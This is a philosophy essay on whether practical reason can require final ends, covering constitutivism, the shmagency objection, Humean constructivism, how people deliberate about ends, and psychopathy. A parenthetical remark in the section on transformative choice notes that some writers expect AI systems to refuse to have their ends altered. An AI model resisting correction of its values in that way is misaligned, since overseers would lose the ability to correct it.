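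None of these explanations proves that the reaction is mistaken. Realists can say that a firm and widely shared judgment deserves some trust until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. They can add that philosophers rely on similar judgments when they call the man singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel irrational. A Humean who trusts her reaction to him needs a reason to distrust her reaction to the Tuesday man. She might say that the singer fails by his own standard, since he intends to live. The cases do differ in this way, but the difference supports her only if people can't fail by any other standard, which realists deny.

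Philosophers can also agree about a case but disagree about what explains it. Parfit and Sobel both think that everyone has reason to avoid future agony, and each has a theory that accounts for this. To decide between the theories, we would need someone who will be in agony but has no desire, present or future, that avoiding it would serve. Parfit can describe such a person because he thinks that one can intensely dislike a sensation without wanting anything. Sobel suspects that disliking is itself a kind of desire, in which case no such person could exist.

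## Arguments from what it takes to be an agent

The man who counts grass seems irrational to Piper and merely unusual to Rawls, and another example is unlikely to settle the matter. Some philosophers therefore look for an argument that doesn't depend on our reactions to strange people. Their strategy, called constitutivism, is to try to find something that every agent must do or value in order to act at all. If they succeed, the bottle-top collector already does or values this thing whenever she reaches for a bottle top, and she could reject what follows from it only by ceasing to act.

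A chess player has to aim at checkmate for as long as she plays, because someone who moves the pieces without that aim isn't playing chess. But she can always give up chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists must therefore show both that requirements of reason or morality follow from the nature of agency and that agency, unlike chess, is not optional.

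These arguments also have to leave room for failure, because a requirement that nobody could break would not guide anyone. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard compares actions with houses. A house is for shelter, so a builder whose roof lets in the rain has built a bad house, but he was still building a house. Korsgaard thinks the function of an action is to make the person who performs it a single agent and not a heap of competing impulses. A bad action does this badly, but it is still an action.

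### Why taking means might require something more

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, had already argued that nobody can accept the requirement to take means to one's ends and stop there. In one of her examples, a woman decides to conquer her fear of roller coasters by riding one, but at the last moment she walks away in terror. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the instrumental principle is a requirement, people must be able to break it by having an end, knowing the means and not taking them.
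2. Suppose that a person's end is whatever she most wants at the time. As the woman walks away, she most wants to escape, and walking is a good way to do it. She has not broken the principle, and on this account nobody ever could.
3. To say that she failed, we have to say that riding was still her end although a stronger desire moved her. Having an end must therefore involve more than desire. She must have *willed* it, which means committing herself to bringing it about.
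4. This commitment must have some authority over her fear. Otherwise her walking away would only be a change in what she was doing, with nothing wrong in it.
5. She must therefore think that there is a reason to ride. The instrumental principle can't supply this reason, since it only tells her what to do given her ends. There must be some other principle that does.

The conclusion has a modest reading and an ambitious one. On the modest reading, anyone who wills an end must regard it as worth pursuing, so that, in Korsgaard's phrase, "your willing the end in a sense makes it good". The collector already meets this condition, because she thinks bottle tops are well worth collecting. Korsgaard intends the ambitious reading, on which nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless reason also requires certain ends. Even from this, the collector learns only that some ends are required,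 not which ones.

The modest reading conflicts with what Wallace (2001) calls cleverness in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*. A man may believe that he has no good reason to continue an affair and still arrange it skillfully, with a second phone and a convincing story about late meetings. He seems able to will an end and reason well about how to achieve it without thinking it good.

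One objection to the ambitious reading comes from Kant's own view that everyone has happiness as an end by nature. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, takes this end to be normative for us although no principle assigns it to us, and notes that Korsgaard departs from Kant in holding that ends get their normative status only from such a principle. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who sets out to kill someone and is in some sense committed to the means. Korsgaard wants to say that the Mafioso's own use of reason already commits him to morality. Kong argues that this confuses the standards for planning well, which are being effective and having the facts right, with the separate moral standards by which his plan can be condemned.

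A Humean can also resist step 4 with the wide-scope version of the instrumental principle, which requires the woman either to get on the ride or to give up her intention to ride. If she walks away while still intending to ride, she violates the principle, whether or not riding was worth doing. The Humean can therefore explain how she could fail without granting her end any authority. But this doesn't explain why she should care whether her intentions are coherent, and Korsgaard could raise her question again about coherence.

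### Doing without the norm, or without a ground for it

Finlay agrees with Korsgaard that a consistent Humean isn't entitled to the instrumental principle, and gives it up. He looks for the best version of the principle by ruling out others. It can't require us to take the means to everything we want, because someone might long for world peace, believe that only a massacre would bring it about, and reasonably do nothing. It can't require us to succeed either, since a man who trips over his shoelaces is clumsy but not irrational. This leaves roughly the wide-scope principle, which is only about what people intend.

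Finlay argues that nobody can break this principle, because to intend an end is to intend to do what is necessary to bring it about. If I intend to avoid stepping on the kitten in the dark, and think I can do so only by turning on the light, I already intend to turn on the light. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again but lights a cigarette an hour later looks like a counterexample. Finlay replies that the smoker has abandoned his resolution, has replaced it with a new one (that this cigarette will be the last), or is deceiving himself about what he resolved.

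This is believable about many smokers. But Finlay would also have to say that the man singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel no longer intends to live. And he admits that we credit people with intentions they aren't thinking about, so someone in a rage might overlook an intention without cancelling it. One of his answers is that she didn't really intend the end at that moment. But intentions that came and went so easily would be of little use in planning anything that takes more than a few hours.

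Finlay accepts that we can tell people what they ought to do to achieve their ends. "If you want a modern defence of rationalism, you should read Korsgaard" is good advice, but he thinks it only identifies which book would serve someone's purpose, and that reason does not require her to read it.

Most Humeans would rather keep the instrumental principle. Donald Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) suggests in its title that they could hold that the principle binds us without any further ground. Every theory of reasons has to leave something ungrounded. If Korsgaard asks what gives the instrumental principle its authority, a Humean can ask the same about the self-government on which she bases it. Finlay finds this unsatisfying, and asks what harm there could be in disobeying a command that has neither a justification nor a penalty. A Kantian can add that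 a Humean who accepts one ungrounded requirement has no general objection to a second. The Humean then has to argue that concern for other people, say, is less obviously a requirement than taking the means to one's ends. That is quite plausible, but he can no longer claim that requirements of reason are suspect as such.

### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard had proposed a required end in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she imagines a lawyer whose client has left his fortune to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later will, properly made out, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could easily destroy it. She would hate herself for doing so, but she can ask whether this feeling is a reason not to. Suppose she decides that it isn't, because destroying this particular will would do nothing but good. She can then ask why doing good should count as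 a reason either. Korsgaard thinks that human beings can step back like this from any desire, and that once they have, they can't act until they endorse one. She then argues:

1. To decide which desires to endorse, the lawyer needs a principle, and it comes from what Korsgaard calls her practical identity. This is a description under which she values herself, such as lawyer, mother or Catholic.
2. She could give up any one of these identities. But if she had none at all, nothing would count for her as a reason, and she could not act.
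3. She therefore needs some practical identity, and she needs it because she is a reflective animal, whatever else she happens to be.
4. Her particular identities can have authority over her only if she thinks it matters that she meets this need. She must therefore value herself as a reflective animal, which Korsgaard calls valuing her own humanity.
5. She must value other people's humanity too.

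One might object to step 4 that people needn't value whatever makes other things valuable to them. Insulin is valuable to a man because he has diabetes, but he would gladly be rid of the diabetes. Korsgaard could answer that he wants to be rid of it for the sake of other things he values, whereas the lawyer can't reject her need for reasons on any basis without treating that basis as a reason. This shows that she can't coherently act on the view that nothing matters. It is less clear that she must value her humanity, as opposed to her children or her work.

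Step 5 is harder, and Korsgaard agrees with her critics that consistency alone doesn't establish it. If my humanity makes my ends matter to me, consistency requires me to admit only that yours makes your ends matter to you, which we could both accept while remaining enemies.

Korsgaard argues for step 5 by claiming that reasons are public in the same way as the meanings of words. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could be no language which only its speaker could in principle understand, and Korsgaard thinks there could be no purely private reasons either. When a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they are making one decision together rather than each consulting a private list of reasons and announcing the result. And if a man is tormenting a stranger who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", he can't hear the question as mere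 noise. He realises that he would resent it and think that his tormentor was obliged to stop. Korsgaard concludes that the stranger has given him a reason to stop.

These examples show that people can share reasons and often do. But a person can understand a reason without sharing it. Two people running for the last seat on a train understand each other's reasons, and each runs faster as a result. The tormentor may also understand the question, see that the stranger has good reason to want him to stop, and still carry on.

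If all five steps worked, the collector would have to treat humanity as an end in other people as well as in herself. She couldn't lie or steal to get bottle tops, and she would have some reason to help people in need, but she could go on collecting. If only the first four steps worked, she would have to value herself but owe nothing to anyone else.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

Alan Gewirth tried to reach other people by a different route in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He thought that every agent must accept the following claims from her own point of view:

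1. I am acting for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, though perhaps not morally good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue them.
3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore hold that I have a right to them, so that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
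6. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

Critics mostly attack step 4. The collector can't do without her freedom and will fight anyone who tries to take it, but she need not think that they are doing anything wrong. Similarly, a chess player may need her queen to win, and defend it, without thinking that her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

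Gewirth could reply that the "ought" in step 4 is not yet a moral one, and only expresses what the agent demands from others given her own needs. This makes step 4 easier to accept, but it weakens step 6. If my "ought" only expresses what I demand given my needs, consistency requires me to admit that other agents can make the same demand given theirs, but it doesn't require me to do what they demand. Gewirth faces the same gap that Korsgaard tried to close by arguing that reasons are public.

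If Gewirth were right, the collector would have to not interfere with other people's freedom and well-being, and would have to help them when their basic well-being was at stake and she could do so without comparable loss to herself. But she would not have to care about them for their own sake, so these duties would limit how she pursued her final ends without giving her a new one.

### Two later versions

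J. David Velleman starts from something more modest than humanity or rights. He thinks that action aims at intelligibility, so agents try to do what makes sense to them. In one of his examples, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly forgets what he is doing there and stops until he remembers. Velleman takes this as a sign that we are always trying to understand what we are doing, and that a consideration counts as a reason for an action if the action would make sense in light of it.

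This aim constrains final ends very little. The collector's life makes excellent sense to her, and the coherent Caligula's life makes excellent sense to him. Velleman thinks the aim may constrain them more over time, because people who live together also want to make sense to one another, and this encourages shared ways of life that are easier to justify to everyone. He says this tendency favours morality but does not claim that reason requires morality, so on his account a tyrant who made perfect sense to himself and his subjects would not have made a mistake.

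Michael Smith's version would impose much more. Smith left open whether reason requires everyone to have certain desires in his defence of the Humean theory of motivation, but in papers from 2013 and 2015 he argued that it does. He thinks of an agent as something that learns about the world and uses what it learns to realise its desires. An ideal agent does both as well as possible, whatever it wants.

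These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a novelist badly wants to believe that her book is good. The surest way to satisfy this desire might be to ignore the reviews, but then she would know less about the world. Smith argues that an ideal agent would have an even stronger desire not to interfere with her own ability to form true beliefs. Since she needs to go on thinking and acting, she would also want to make sure she still had these abilities later. Smith then extends both desires to other people. Any agent depends on others much as she depends on her own later self, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to stop at herself. He concludes that an ideal agent would want to help everyone to have and use their rational capacities, and would want not to hinder them. Smith thinks our reasons depend on what our ideal selves would want, so on his view we all have reasons to do the same.

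If this argument worked, it would give everyone two final ends and leave people free to pursue whatever else was compatible with them. The collector would have a reason to teach her neighbour to read, whether or not she liked him. The extension to other people is the doubtful part. Someone can depend on others without wanting them to flourish, as a slave owner depends on slaves, and she can often get their cooperation by bribes or threats. Smith might reply that such methods are less reliable, but then concern for others is only a means to her being a capable agent. If he instead claims that favouring oneself is arbitrary, he seems to assume a substantive requirement of the sort he hoped to derive.

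### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that constitutivism would fail even if one of these derivations were correct. Suppose nobody counts as an agent unless she aims to constitute herself. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he doesn't care whether he counts as an agent and is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very like an agent but without that aim. The supposed requirements would bind him only if he had a reason to be an agent, and constitutivists can't find this reason in the nature of agency.

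Enoch compares agency with chess. The rules and aim of chess settle which move is best in the game, but they don't give anyone a reason to make it. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates the point with a game in a building about to collapse. The best chess move may be to advance the rook, but the player should get up and leave.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people exercise agency in everything they do intentionally, including starting or leaving a game of chess. Second, deciding whether to be an agent already involves exercising agency, because weighing reasons is something agents do, whereas people can decide whether to play chess without playing it. If the shmagent sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent and means to consider the answer, he is already an agent.

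Constitutivists sometimes express this by saying that agency is inescapable. Silverstein points out that people escape it all the time by falling asleep. I can't *choose* to stop being an agent without exercising my agency, but I also can't leave my office without first doing something in it, and I can still leave. Enoch had also observed that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. Whether she should be falling is hardly a question for someone falling from a great height, but it would be odd to infer that she has a reason to fall.

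Silverstein thinks a better reply separates two questions that both sound like "Why be an agent?" The first comes from an agent wondering whether to remain one, for instance when she considers taking a general anaesthetic or throwing herself on a grenade to save her comrades. This question makes sense, and the norms of agency can answer it, sometimes in favour of stopping. The second comes from an imagined someone who isn't an agent. Silverstein argues that it makes no sense, because to ask about reasons is to ask what an agent should do. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen adds that constitutivists don't need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent, since the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be one.

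These replies seem to work against anyone who actually asks Enoch's question. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch defended his objection and compared it with sceptical challenges about knowledge. The comparison helps him in one respect, because we can take a sceptical argument seriously without supposing that a real sceptic is making it. Similarly, the shmagent's failure as a conversational partner doesn't prove that the aims of agency have authority.

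### A planner without the aim

Enoch and his critics discuss someone who talks like a philosopher. Suppose instead that we meet an alien that builds dams. It surveys rivers, predicts floods, orders timber years ahead and changes its plans when they go wrong. It has learned enough of our language to haggle over prices. But it never asks whether its urge to build is a reason to build, has no wish to understand itself, and values its own abilities only because they help it build dams. It is about to flood a valley where people live.

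According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory of action, the creature acts intentionally if the right mental states cause its behaviour in the right way. Its beliefs, goals and plans lead it to build, so it seems to qualify easily. Constitutivists may mean something more demanding by "agent", and the consequences of their arguments depend on what they mean.

| Argument | Does the dam-builder count as an agent? | What the argument would require of it |
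|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard's | Only in the way that other animals do, because it never steps back from its urges | Nothing |
| Gewirth's | Yes, because it acts for purposes | To respect the rights of the people in the valley, while wanting whatever it likes |
| Velleman's | No, because it doesn't try to make sense of itself | Nothing |
| Smith's | Yes, and a very capable one | To want to help other rational beings and not to hinder them |

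Korsgaard might deny that such a creature is possible. She could say that anything able to revise a plan can question what it is doing, and that nothing prevents it from questioning its ends too. But the dam-builder revises its plans by asking whether a road will carry the timber or a wall will hold the water. It could answer all such questions correctly without ever asking whether dams are worth building, just as an accountant can find the errors in a firm's books without asking whether the firm should exist.

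Ferrero accepts that there can be beings who are wholly indifferent to the standards of agency, but denies that they are a problem for constitutivism. His reply to Enoch depends on the shmagent asking for a reason, which the dam-builder never does. If the dam-builder isn't an agent in Ferrero's sense, the requirements of agency don't apply to it. This is consistent, but it makes constitutivism much less ambitious than it first appeared. The requirements would apply only to beings who reflect on their reasons, and a being could be extremely good at getting what it wanted without doing so.

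The dam-builder example does not settle the dispute in Enoch's favour either. Enoch thinks constitutivists must give the shmagent a reason to be an agent, but a creature that never considers reasons would ignore that one too. As a realist, Enoch can still say that the dam-builder has a reason not to flood the valley. A constitutivist who denies that the dam-builder is an agent must say that it has no such reason, although we have excellent reasons to stop it.

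Gewirth and Smith avoid this result because they start from conceptions of agency that the dam-builder satisfies. They then have to show that its agency commits it to concern for other people, and the disputed steps seem no more convincing here than they did with the collector. The dam-builder can put up a fence to keep us out without claiming any right to be left alone. It can also protect its own capacities, because its dams depend on them, while treating ours as an obstacle.

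### Form without content

Sharon Street's defence of the man indifferent to future Tuesdays rests on Humean constructivism, her view that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values. Like Korsgaard, she starts from the point of view of beings who value things, but she thinks the nature of valuing determines only its form.

An example shows what Street means by form. A man says that he has overwhelming reason to be in Rome tonight, that he can get there only by flying, and that he has no reason to board a plane. If he understands what he is saying and is thinking clearly, we would conclude that he doesn't really think he has reason to be in Rome. Taking the means to be worthwhile is part of what it is to value an end, as having a child is part of what it is to be a parent. This is close to what Finlay says about intentions, except that Street allows people to make mistakes about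 means when they are confused or not paying attention.

Street rejects a step in Korsgaard's argument. At this step, a lawyer who has seen that she needs some practical identity asks whether it really matters that she has one. Street argues that if the lawyer keeps some of her values while asking this, the answer depends on which ones she keeps. If she first tries to set all her values aside, she has nothing left to judge an answer by. She can therefore go on valuing her children and her work without valuing humanity as such.

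On Street's view, the collector has to give up collecting bottle tops only if it conflicts with things she values more. If what the dam-builder does amounts to valuing dams, it has good reason to flood the valley. Enoch's objection has less force against this view than against Korsgaard's, because Street doesn't claim that any end binds everyone and so doesn't need to give anyone a reason to accept one.

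Korsgaard could ask why the nature of valuing should settle so much about means and nothing about ends. Street has no proof that it can't settle anything about ends. Her case rests largely on the failure of attempts to derive an end from the nature of valuing, and a single successful derivation would refute her.

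## How people deliberate about final ends

People choose what to live for without a proof that every agent must value something, and some seem to choose better than others. A man who becomes a dentist because his father was one, and notices at forty that he has never liked the work, seems to have thought less carefully than his sister, who tried three trades before choosing one. Bertrand Russell wrote that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends", and anyone who agrees with him has to explain what the sister did better.

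Aristotle seems to support Russell, since he remarked that we deliberate about what contributes to ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him and to Bernard Williams the claim that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. For example, someone who looks up which of two trains is faster is only finding out a fact. She begins to deliberate when she sees that the faster one would make her leave her mother's birthday lunch early, because she is then weighing one thing she cares about against another.

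For example, Marta has lost her job and has enough money to last a year. She wants a good working life for its own sake, but she can't look for means to it because she doesn't know what it would consist of. A Humean can say that she is finding out what she already wanted, or that she is serving a higher-order desire (a desire about her own desires), such as the wish to have work she cares about.

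### Saying what the end is

Aristotle's remark leaves room for reasoning about ends if the parts of an end count among the things that contribute to it. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads him in this way, and thinks he treated working out what the end is as partly an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong, as a self-indulgent man does. (Some scholars think Aristotle meant his remark literally, and left reflection on ends to a kind of reasoning other than deliberation.)

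Marta begins with "helping people", but that describes her old job, settling claims for people she never met. She tries "working with my hands", and remembers a miserable summer in a cannery. After some weeks she arrives at a craft she can keep getting better at, practised for people she meets. Philosophers call this specifying an end. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) treats it as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing an answer from a rule. Richardson thinks it is possible because the ends we start with need not be "absolute" in form. "Help people" never meant that Marta should help everyone in every way she could, so she can narrow it without abandoning it.

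Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that this amounts to deliberating about ends. A man choosing between ties may take it for granted that he will wear a suit, and Marta has likewise never asked whether to want a good working life, the vague end she began with. But she now has a definite end as well, and if she comes to pursue her craft for its own sake, her thinking will have led her to a new final end.

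The Humean will say that Marta wanted this all along, which is often plausible. Perhaps she was bored at her desk and cheerful on the rare days when a claimant came into the office. Sinhababu looked for signs like these in Roberta's case, and Marta's weeks of thought may have shown her a desire she already had. This explanation is less plausible if teaching would have fit the signs equally well, because there may then have been no fact, before she decided, about which of the two she wanted. The Humean can reply that she reasoned as far as her desires allowed and then picked between the two arbitrarily, as one picks from a shelf of identical soup tins.

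### Making ends fit together

If a person merely picks one way to specify an end, specifying it isn't much of an achievement for reason. Millgram (1993) raises the same doubt in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*. He thinks people clearly do specify ends, but he is less sure that any standards govern how they do it. Richardson proposed a standard in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which is that a person should specify an end in the way that best fits all her other ends. On his view, trained perception of the situation helps her notice which of those ends are at stake.

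Marta wants to have supper with her daughter and to live near her father, who is frail. Midwifery would match her description of a good working life, but it would take her away at night. A cousin suggests piano tuning. Tuners mostly work by day, and there are pianos everywhere. But the training includes evening classes, so Marta reconsiders the suppers. She concludes that what matters is a time each day when her daughter can talk to her, and that this could be breakfast instead.

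Instrumentalists can accept most of this as a search for the plan that best satisfies Marta's existing desires, and Williams's broad notion of deliberation covers it too. The suppers are harder for them to explain. If she had only wanted time to talk, she has discovered a fact about herself. But she may have wanted the suppers for their own sake, as a family custom, and given them up because the new end fitted better with her others. In that case the plan has changed some of the desires by which she was judging it. A Humean could attribute to her a standing desire for her ends to fit together. Many people have such a desire, but it would be odd if someone too confused to have it therefore had no reason to sort out her ends.

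Yehezkel tries to show that reason can reject a final end even when the person has no other desire it could conflict with. Naomi's only desire is to go to Sara's party. She realises that she is too far away to get there before it finishes, so she stops intending to go, although she still wants to. Yehezkel counts something as a person's end only if she intends to bring it about, so he concludes that reason has removed Naomi's end. An opponent may say that she merely lacks the means. Yehezkel answers with a second case, in which the fault is in the end itself. Naomi dreams of moving to a village and cutting the hair of all and only the inhabitants who don't cut their own. Once she lived there, she would have to cut her own hair if and only if she didn't.

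Yehezkel's argument proves less than he hopes. Instrumentalists can agree that it is incoherent to intend what one knows to be impossible. They think desires are beyond criticism, and Naomi still has her desire when she stays at home. Yehezkel also argues that if we could use reason to determine which possible states of affairs to avoid, we could use it to determine which to pursue, since avoiding a life without ice cream is the same as pursuing one with it. But he doesn't name any possible state of affairs that everyone is rationally required to avoid. He claims only that someone could coherently construct a theory that did, as Kant tried to.

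### Wanting something to want

Suppose Marta's trouble is worse, and nothing attracts her at all. She still hates having nothing to aim at. Schmidtz would say she has a "maieutic" end (from the Greek for midwifery), an end you achieve by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career, chooses surgery, and comes to pursue it for its own sake.

Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate can pursue surgery as a final end even if she took it up in order to have a career. Schmidtz may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he could easily still want to write after he retires. If Kate practised surgery only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But her teenage wish to settle on a career disappears because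 she has fulfilled it, and that doesn't make surgery pointless.

Here the Humean has nothing to redescribe, because Schmidtz relies only on means and ends. He says he has shown how final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends per se. One can still ask what justifies the wish for something to live for. Schmidtz suggests that having something to live for helps us survive, and that survival, which begins as an instinct, gains a point once we have things to live for. He accepts that this is circular but doesn't think the circle is vicious, and he compares the original instinct to a launching pad that a rocket leaves behind. But collecting bottle tops could equally help the bottle-top collector survive and give that survival a point.

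Schmidtz can still question her choice by asking whether collecting draws on her talents, whether it is difficult enough to be satisfying, and how it affects her capacity to care about anything else. A chess grandmaster, for example, may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. Such questions might help Marta compare tuning with midwifery. If they don't settle the matter, Schmidtz thinks she can reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it. People buy cars in much the same way when no model is clearly best, so the choice of means can be just as underdetermined as the choice of ends.

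### Learning what is worth wanting

Marta agrees to carry a tuner's bag for a week, mainly to please her cousin. On the third day she realises she has forgotten to eat lunch.

Millgram describes a real woman, Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. When a tree lost almost all its leaves, she tried to save it only because replacing it would be expensive. Its recovery thrilled her, and she decided that her next job would involve nursing living things. Millgram thinks she learned from experience what was worth wanting, much as people learn general facts by observing particular cases. In a later book he called this practical induction.

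A Humean could redescribe Michelle as having always wanted pleasure and learned by ordinary induction that reviving trees provides it. Millgram replies that this mistakes pleasure, which is evidence, for the goal. Similarly, people usually end an inquiry more convinced than they began it, but their goal is the truth, not the feeling of conviction. Someone who wanted only that feeling might seek out well-groomed young salesmen whom he can't help believing, but this would stop working once he noticed what he was doing. Millgram takes pleasure to be a fallible judgment that what one is experiencing is desirable, and he thinks it becomes hollow for people who chase it without caring whether the judgment is right. Displeasure is also evidence, as when Pat, a dancer who kept losing jobs as a waitress, eventually took her constant crying as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing.

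A Humean needn't mention pleasure, however. Marta may have had a general desire for absorbing work and discovered that tuning satisfies it. Buckareff raises a similar objection in his review of Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997), using the example of a pint of Guinness. He predicts that he will enjoy it because he has enjoyed it before, and that prediction, together with an ordinary desire for that sort of beer, explains his choice. Millgram answers that in an unfamiliar area of life we often have no desire that matches what we learn, and that the background desires instrumentalists supply become emptier as they become more general. If a man stops wanting a blender because he would rather have a food processor, the instrumentalist can say that he really wanted a gadget. If he then decides on expensive spices, the instrumentalist has to say that he wanted excitement in the kitchen. Eventually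 the instrumentalist may say that he wanted happiness, but nobody can look for means to happiness before deciding what it would consist of.

Buckareff isn't certain that this answers the objection, and in Marta's case it probably doesn't. "Absorbing work" is general but not empty, and she could have told us beforehand that she wanted it. Millgram's answer is more persuasive for a man who has always found dogs a nuisance, inherits one, and discovers that he values its company. It would be strained to say he wanted a dog all along. A Humean might say that living with the dog gave him a new desire without any reasoning on his part. But if the man can say what he had failed to appreciate about dogs, and would change his mind if he found that he only enjoyed the novelty, he seems to have done more than acquire a desire.

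### Acting for a value one cannot yet see

Marta can hear whether a piano is in tune. The old tuner tells her that some pianos are merely correct and others sing, but she can't hear any difference. That is partly why she enrols on the course.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people like Marta act for a value that they know they grasp only dimly. One of her examples is a student who takes a classical music class to learn to appreciate the music. The student can't be acting on the value of music as a music lover sees it, because she doesn't yet see it that way. If she wanted only a good mark, she wouldn't be trying to appreciate the music. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate an understanding that the student hopes to gain.

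The Humean can say that Marta wants to become someone who hears what the tuner hears, and that the course is a means to this. People can want what they can't describe, as a child may want whatever is in the parcel. But the child has no idea of the contents that anyone could improve, whereas Marta has a crude idea of what makes a piano sing. She expects to find out that it is crude and lets the tuner correct it, as though there is something to be right about. A new recruit to a cult that promises deep insight behaves the same way, and he may feel just as strongly that he is learning. Aspiration therefore shows that people treat values as something they can learn about, but it doesn't show that they do learn.

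### Ends that stay fixed and choices that change them

Marta has never been willing to move away from her father. The best course is two hundred miles away, and her brother has offered to look after him, but she can't bring herself to go. Harry Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. In one of his examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she can't. Unlike an addict with a craving, she doesn't want to be free of the concern that stops her. Frankfurt also thought that people must already care about some things before they can ask how to live. Schmidtz agrees that we need a stable place to start, but adds that we may outgrow it, as we outgrow childhood.

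Humeans can readily accept that some ends come before deliberation and differ between people. But an end that someone can't give up at will may still be open to reason. People can't give up beliefs at will either, yet they readily lose them when they see contrary evidence. Millgram even argues against instrumentalism from the fact that we can't desire at will. As Buckareff reports the argument, a desire can serve as a basis for inference only if it involves commitments about its own grounds, and instrumentalists need ultimate desires that have no such commitments.

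In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asked how anyone can rationally choose an experience that will change what they value. Her main example is having a first child, but training as a tuner might have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In three years Marta may wince at the old upright piano her friends play carols on, and care more about the tuning of a bass string than she can now imagine. She can't tell what that would be like, so she can't judge how good it would be. She also has to decide whether to go by her current values or the ones she would have then. Decision theory doesn't help with this, because it takes her preferences as given. Working tuners can tell her something, but the training shaped their tastes too, so their satisfaction, like that of Schmidtz's grandmaster, may not show that the choice was a good one.

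Paul suggested that people in this position can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. That desire fits the Humean account easily, since it is another desire about oneself. It lets Marta choose sensibly without assuming that her later values would be better. Someone who judged every change by her present ends would often refuse to have them altered (some writers expect this of AI systems). Marta has less reason to refuse, because one of her present ends is to find better ones.

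### Where careful deliberation leads

If reason required everyone to have a particular end, we would expect careful deliberators to converge on it from different starting points. Millgram considers the objection that they don't, because people enjoy different things. He replies that people agree more than this suggests, since many pleasures are standard enough to support large industries, and that different things really are desirable for different people. This is a reasonable defence of practical induction, but it limits what anyone can learn that way. If tuning is worth wanting for Marta but not for her brother, she has learned nothing from her week with the tuner about what he should want.

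Pauer-Studer (2007), in *Instrumental Rationality Versus Practical Reason*, also argues that practical rationality includes critical reflection on ends, but denies that this commits us to Kant's identification of rationality with morality. She uses Amartya Sen's example of someone who is cutting off his toes. He would do it more effectively with a sharp knife than a blunt one, but we wouldn't call his behaviour rational on that account.

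The bottle-top collector could accept that conclusion. She could ask what she likes about collecting, consider whether it leaves enough time for her brother, and spend a month doing something else to see how much she missed it. She might then adopt a different final end and be able to say why it was better. She might also go back to her bottle tops, and nothing in these methods guarantees that this would be a mistake.

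## Evidence from psychopathy and brain injury

If good reasoning led people to care about one another, we would expect people who don't care to reason badly. Many psychopaths seem intelligent and know what other people expect, but they hurt others without feeling guilty. Some people who were considerate and reliable behave irresponsibly after an injury or a tumour damages the front of the brain, although they do as well as ever on intelligence tests.

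People with psychopathy and people with brain injuries matter for motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If internalism is true, convincing the bottle-top collector that she ought to stop would give her some motivation to stop. An amoralist, who judges that he ought to keep a promise but feels no motivation to keep it, would show that internalism is false. Psychologists can test real people, whereas philosophers can say whatever suits their theories about what an imaginary amoralist really believes.

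### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. Some of its 20 items, such as lack of remorse, are about a person's emotions, and others, such as impulsiveness, are about their way of life. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, Hare requires a total score of at least 30 for a diagnosis.

The most influential experiment used a test that Elliot Turiel had developed for children. By age four, most children think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how James Blair gave a version of this test in 1995 to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The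 other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths responded to both kinds of act in the same way. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't fully understand moral wrongness. Neil Levy wrote that for them, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking.

Blair's result does not fit Levy's description very well. As *Psychopaths and blame* points out, the psychopaths tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever permitted them. If they had thought of hitting as a breach of convention, they should have said that permission made it acceptable. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show that they had learned the rules, which prisoners hoping for release have reason to do.

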